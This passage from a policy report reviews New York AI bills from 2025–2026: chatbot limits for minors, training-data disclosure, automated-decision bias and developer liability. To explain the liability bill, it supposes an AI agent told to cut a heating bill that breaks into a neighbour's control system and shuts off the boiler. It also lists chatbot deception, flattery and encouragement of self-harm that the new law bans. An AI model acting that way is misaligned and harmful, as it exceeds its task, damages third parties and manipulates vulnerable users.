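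Hochul's January 2026 budget proposal would have required clear labels on all AI-generated content and banned deceptive AI content in politics. The final budget included neither measure.

On November 20, 2026, however, Hochul vetoed another AI disclosure bill, partly on free speech grounds. Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, reported that the bill would have required generative AI systems to display a notice that their output may be inaccurate. Assemblymember Clyde Vanel and State Senator Kristen Gonzalez sponsored the bill, which passed almost unanimously. Hochul objected to an "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" that would also cover artistic work not meant to be factual. Trade groups representing OpenAI, Meta and other technology companies had raised constitutional concerns, and Netflix and the Motion Picture Association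 had also lobbied on the bill.

Vanel's bill would have put a general accuracy warning on a system's interface, whatever the system was producing, while the Stop Deepfakes Act calls for specific facts about individual files. A warning that a fantasy painting "may be inaccurate" makes little sense, but a record that AI made it can be correct and useful. The Stop Deepfakes Act exempts some editing but not artistic work.

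The veto is still a bad sign for the latest version of the act. The 2025 version mostly dealt with data inside files, which viewers might never see. Bores's 2026 amendments added a requirement that platforms display that data, which made the act more useful to viewers but also more open to the objection that the state is compelling speech.

In December 2025, Hochul signed a narrower law on AI-generated people in ads, which applies only to commercial advertising. It took effect in June 2026, according to Associated Press' *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'* (2026). An exemption for clearly artistic or satirical work, like the one for satire in the 2024 election law, would bring the Stop Deepfakes Act closer to what she has been willing to sign. Vanel hopes to negotiate a compromise on the accuracy warning with Hochul's office in 2027, and the talks may show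 how broad a rule she will accept.

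## Bills on training data, chatbots, automated decisions and liability

### Chatbots for minors

Hochul signed A10379 on October 28, 2026, three weeks before she vetoed the accuracy-warning bill. A10379, which Bores carried in the Assembly and Kristen Gonzalez in the Senate, bans a dozen chatbot features for users under 18, a much heavier restriction on AI output than the warning. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

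The law responds to cases in which teenagers grew attached to chatbots or harmed themselves after talking to one. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, reported that at the signing Hochul shared a letter from a California mother whose 16-year-old son had died by suicide, and said a chatbot had encouraged him. Gioino (2026), in *New York just banned AI chatbots from pretending to be human*, reported that the governor's office also cited a survey by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, which found that 72 percent of teenagers had used an AI companion and 52 percent used one at least a few times a month. These figures don't measure harm. Common Sense Media also helped Gonzalez and the state attorney general's office develop the bill, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*.

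The final text of the law, New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), covers not only companion apps but any generative AI system that people talk to in ordinary language and that gives ongoing, adaptive responses, which would include general assistants such as ChatGPT. It exempts customer service bots and research or technical tools if they can't respond on other subjects. It also exempts systems that businesses use internally.

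A chatbot may not do any of the following with a minor:

1. Suggest that it is human, alive or has human emotions, even as a fictional character
2. Claim a personal or professional relationship with the user, or the role of an authority figure
3. Present its output as personal opinion, or make emotional appeals
4. Flatter the user
5. Bring up the user's emotions without being asked
6. Use health or personal information from an earlier session, or from more than 12 hours before
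7. Deceive minors about being a machine without feelings
8. Simulate companionship or deceive minors in other ways that the attorney general identifies by regulation
9. Promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse
10. Encourage the user to keep the chats secret, withdraw from people or avoid seeking help
11. Put keeping the user engaged ahead of its safety guardrails
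12. Produce or facilitate sexually explicit material

One ban covers encouraging self-harm, which few people would defend, but some of the others could restrict ordinary conversation. If a 15-year-old asks which of two essay openings is better, a direct answer might count as a personal opinion, and "nice start" might count as flattery. A chatbot might not be allowed to play a waiter for a student practising Spanish. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told LaCasse it was unclear where normal responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins.

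The limit on memory could make a chatbot less safe. If a teenager mentions suicidal thoughts on Monday, the law bars the chatbot from using that information on Tuesday, even to protect the user.

California's September 2026 law requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show what they did about them and submit to an independent audit, Levy (2026) reported in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. New York's law has no audit requirement, so the attorney general will depend heavily on complaints, which the law requires the office to collect through a website.

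Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Penalties run up to $25,000 per violation, and a court can order a company to pay damages or destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. An early version would have let individuals sue as well, according to BillTrack50.

### Age checks

In New York, a company may offer the banned features only to users whose age it has checked, so users of unknown age get the restricted version. The law firm Fox Rothschild notes that most companion chatbot laws, by contrast, protect minors only when the company knows or has reason to believe that a user is a minor.

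Until the state's detailed rules on age checks take effect, a company must check age with a reasonable method that is hard to get around. Clicking a box that says "I am over 18" is not enough. The company must also offer a choice of methods, including at least one that either doesn't rely on government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company. It may use the information it collects for this only to determine age, and must delete it immediately afterwards unless another law requires keeping it.

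These rules reduce the privacy risk but don't remove it. A company could meet the requirement for an alternative to government identification by offering a face scan, which many people would like even less. Users also can't easily confirm that a company has deleted their data. Adults have to go through an age check too if they want a chatbot to remember, for example, last week's medical problem. A company could avoid the checks by giving everyone in New York the restricted version, but then adults would lose those features.

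Age checks also raise a free speech problem, because they make adults identify themselves in some way to get lawful material. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites. That ruling concerned sexual material that states may keep from minors, but New York's law also restricts opinions, compliments and fictional characters, which minors have a right to see elsewhere. Supporters can reply that the state is regulating product design, and courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. The bans on sexual material and encouraging self-harm look easier to defend than the ban on opinions.

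The Assembly still passed the bill unanimously on June 5, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026).

### Training data

Bores's bill A6578, which Andrew Gounardes sponsored in the Senate, would require AI developers to publish a summary of the material they use to train their models. Developers rarely give a full account of this material, so a novelist who suspects that a model was trained on her books, or a patient who suspects that it was trained on a leaked medical file, may have no way to find out.

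The final text, New York State Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Training Data Transparency Act* (2025), lists twelve items that the summary must include. Developers would have to give the sources or owners of their datasets, the approximate amount and types of data, and when they collected and first used the data. They would also have to disclose whether they bought or licensed any of the data, and whether it includes personal information or material under copyright, trademark or patent. Other items cover how they cleaned the data, how it serves the model's purpose and whether they used synthetic data.

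The duty to describe training data would apply to any generative AI system that the public can use in New York, paid or free, if the developer released or substantially modified it in 2022 or later. The bill sets no minimum size for developers, so a startup that fine-tunes someone else's model (trains it further on new data) would have to describe the data it used. The bill exempts only systems for operating aircraft and systems made for national security or defense that only federal entities can use.

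A summary at this level would be of limited use to the novelist. A developer could report that its training data came from public websites and included copyrighted works, as is true of nearly every large language model, and she still wouldn't know whether her books were included. The information on sources and licensing would be more useful to researchers, and to publishers deciding whether to investigate further.

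California passed a similar law in 2024. The two lists of twelve required disclosures are nearly identical, although MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* describes New York's bill as requiring more detailed disclosures. That description better fits the version before the New York State Assembly in March 2025, which also required organizations to tell employees and contractors when a generative AI model was trained substantially on their data, even if the model was for internal use. Bores's final version dropped that requirement.

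Developers' main objection to such laws is that they expose trade secrets. AI companies compete partly through their choice of data, and a list of sources could help a rival copy a model's strengths. xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, made this argument when it sued over California's law in December 2025. New York's bill has no exemption for trade secrets, but it allows a "high-level summary" and general ranges for the amount of data. A developer could therefore probably keep its exact mixture private, though it would be harder to name the sources without revealing trade secrets.

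The bill also has no penalty of its own. The attorney general could still use a general state law against businesses that repeatedly act illegally, but a company would risk little by choosing a vague summary over a detailed one.

The Assembly first passed A6578 in June 2025, and the Senate passed it on June 4, 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Establishes the artificial intelligence training data transparency act*, 2025). In mid-November, New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A6578B* (2025) still listed it as passed by both chambers, with no signature or veto. By November 23, Hochul had acted on a batch of 61 bills (Clark, *Full list*, 2026), and A6578 may have been among them. If it wasn't, she has until the end of the year to decide.

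Developers would have to publish their first summaries by January 1, 2027, so if the governor signed the bill in late December, they would have only days to describe up to five years of models. A chapter amendment could move the deadline.

### Automated decisions

The stated purpose of A768, the New York Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Act, is to prevent the use of AI to discriminate against protected classes, which are groups that discrimination law covers, such as those defined by race or religion (New York State Assembly, *New York Assembly Bill A00768*, 2025). Software that screens job or loan applicants can learn from past decisions and repeat their biases, and a rejected applicant may never know that software was used.

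The 2024 Colorado law behind the bill requires the developers of such systems and the businesses that use them to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. A bank that uses AI to decide on loans, for example, has to assess the system's effects every year and tell applicants that it uses the system. If the bank turns someone down, it has to explain why, let the person correct wrong data and offer an appeal, with a human reviewer where feasible.

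Discrimination in lending and hiring is already illegal, but existing law relies mostly on victims to bring cases, and a single rejected applicant can't see that a system rejects similar applicants more often than others. An annual assessment could reveal the pattern before anyone sues. Opponents can call these duties redundant under existing law, and the assessments would cost money, including for businesses that bought the software and don't know how it works.

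In his December 2025 order on state AI laws, President Trump singled out Colorado's, arguing that it might force AI models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. The concern has some basis, because groups can differ in income or credit history, and an accurate prediction can then produce unequal results. But a lender can also use a measure that disadvantages one group and predicts repayment poorly, and removing it would make the system fairer and more accurate.

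In August 2025, Colorado's legislature postponed the start of its AI law from February to June 30, 2026. The *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026) still listed it among signed laws in April 2026. The delay weakens Bores's case for matching Colorado, since the first state to adopt the standard wasn't ready to apply it.

Gonzalez's New York AI Act overlaps with much of A768, but it would let individuals sue, while A768 would leave enforcement to the attorney general. Private suits would help people whose cases the state doesn't have time to pursue. Businesses tend to fight hardest against allowing such suits because they can't predict how many they would face.

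Neither bill passed. Gonzalez held a hearing on AI regulation at the start of 2026 and had hoped to pass her bill that year, City & State reported. A8884, which appears to be the Assembly version, has been in the Ways and Means Committee since June 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *Relates to the development and use of certain artificial intelligence systems* (2025). A768 never left the Committee on Consumer Affairs and Protection. PolicyRisk's *Enacts the "New York artificial intelligence consumer protection act"* (2025) lists no cosponsors or votes for A768.

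### Liability for harm

In March 2025 Bores told City & State that he wanted AI companies to be "strictly liable for anything that goes wrong." He was almost certainly referring to A8833, the Understanding Artificial Intelligence Responsibility Act, which he introduced that June. It is the only AI liability bill on the New York State Assembly's list of bills he sponsored. The bill is much narrower than he described.

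Under New York State Assembly's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a developer would be strictly liable for an injury only if all of these conditions held:

- The developer did the model's initial training, with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million.
- The model injured someone who wasn't using it, in a way that would count as harm in an ordinary negligence case.
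- A person who did what the model did would have committed negligence, a crime or an intentional tort, which is a deliberate wrong such as trespass.
- Neither the user nor anyone who had modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it.

The bill excludes defamation. Because many wrongs depend on a state of mind, courts would presume that a model had the relevant intent if a person acting the same way would have had it. The developer could present evidence against that presumption, but couldn't argue that AI can't have mental states.

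A developer could also escape strict liability by showing that the model met the standard of care for humans doing the same job. The court would judge the model's conduct regardless of how careful the developer had been. Similarly, an employer is liable for an employee's negligence on the job even if the employer hired and supervised the employee well.

Suppose the manager of an apartment building tells an AI agent to cut the heating bill. The agent unexpectedly breaks into the control system of the building next door and shuts off its boiler on a freezing night. The pipes burst and do $80,000 of damage to a neighbor's apartment.

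Under ordinary negligence law, the neighbor has to show that someone was careless. The manager gave a harmless instruction and had no reason to expect a break-in. The developer may have tested the model as thoroughly as its competitors do. To win, the neighbor would probably need the developer's internal records and an expert to testify that a reasonable company would have prevented the break-in. Getting both could cost more than the damage.

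Under A8833, the neighbor would have to show that the agent caused the damage, that a person who did the same would have broken the law, and that the manager couldn't reasonably have foreseen it. The developer would then owe the $80,000, no matter how well it had tested the agent. But if the pipes had burst in the manager's own apartment, the bill wouldn't apply, because the manager was the user.

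The economic case for strict liability is that the developer is best placed to prevent the harm, while the outsiders who might be harmed can do almost nothing. Suppose extra testing would cost $5 million and prevent an expected $8 million in harm to outsiders. Under negligence law, a developer that already meets industry norms might not have to pay for that harm, in which case skipping the testing saves it $5 million. Under strict liability, it would have to pay even if it wasn't negligent, so testing saves it a net $3 million. Strict liability also doesn't require legislators to know which tests work.

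Liability is a weaker incentive to prevent very large harms, because a company can't pay more than it owns. A disaster that causes ten times more damage than the company can pay for costs it no more than one that just bankrupts it. Rules that apply before release, like those in the RAISE Act, are better suited to that kind of risk.

Insurance could cover part of the gap, though the bill doesn't require it. Insurers price car coverage using decades of claims, and one driver's crash rarely causes another's. They have little claims history for advanced AI, and a flaw in a popular model could produce thousands of claims in the same week. Coverage might therefore be very expensive or exclude the worst cases. Still, a company that can spend $100 million on training could pay many ordinary claims itself.

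Open models, which anyone can download and run, are a harder case. A developer can't monitor or recall the copies, but it could remain liable for what they do years later. Some companies would probably stop releasing their most powerful models this way. A product nobody can recall arguably needs especially careful testing, but the developer may have little reason to accept the risk, because much of the benefit of an open model goes to people who pay the developer nothing.

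Under A8833, a developer wouldn't be strictly liable for conduct that the user intended. The bill therefore largely avoids a common objection to AI liability, that it blames developers for what users do. This limit also means the bill wouldn't apply to someone who deliberately used a model to design a bioweapon, one of the dangers Bores talks about most.

The test of what users could anticipate may create a loophole. If the developer in the heating example had warned customers that its agents sometimes break into other systems, it could argue that the manager should have anticipated the break-in. The neighbor would then have to rely on ordinary negligence law. Such warnings are good for users, but here they could also shift the cost of the damage from the developer to the victim.

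Legislators never debated these points on the floor. In July 2025, the New York State Assembly's *A08833 Summary* listed no cosponsors and no matching Senate bill for A8833. The bill was still in committee in January 2026, according to BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025).

### Why some bills passed

The chatbot and training data bills passed both chambers, and the Stop Deepfakes Act very probably did too. City & State left it out of its June list, but O'Donnell Solutions' *2026 End-of-Session Legislative Summary* (2026) records a 141–0 vote for it in the Assembly and a 60–1 vote in the Senate.

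The clearest documented difference between the bills is how much support they had. Fourteen senators from both parties sponsored the chatbot bill, and the attorney general and Common Sense Media helped write it. The training data bill had eight cosponsors in the Assembly. A768 and A8833 had none, which suggests that Bores put less effort into them, though he may have sought cosponsors and found none.

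Industry opposition is a weaker explanation. Technology companies lobbied against the training data bill in 2025, according to City & State, but it passed the next year. Its requirement to inform employees was dropped before then, though nothing on record connects that change to the lobbying. A768 may have stalled because it would affect so many businesses, and A8833 because it could cost the largest AI companies a great deal, but no legislator or committee publicly gave either reason. Strictness doesn't explain which bills passed either, since the chatbot law is among the strictest in the country and passed the Assembly unanimously.

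Bores expected Gonzalez's bill to move first, which may explain why he didn't push A768, but not why hers also failed. A8833 had little chance of becoming law because Bores introduced it about a week before the Assembly finished its 2025 session and no senator carried a matching bill.
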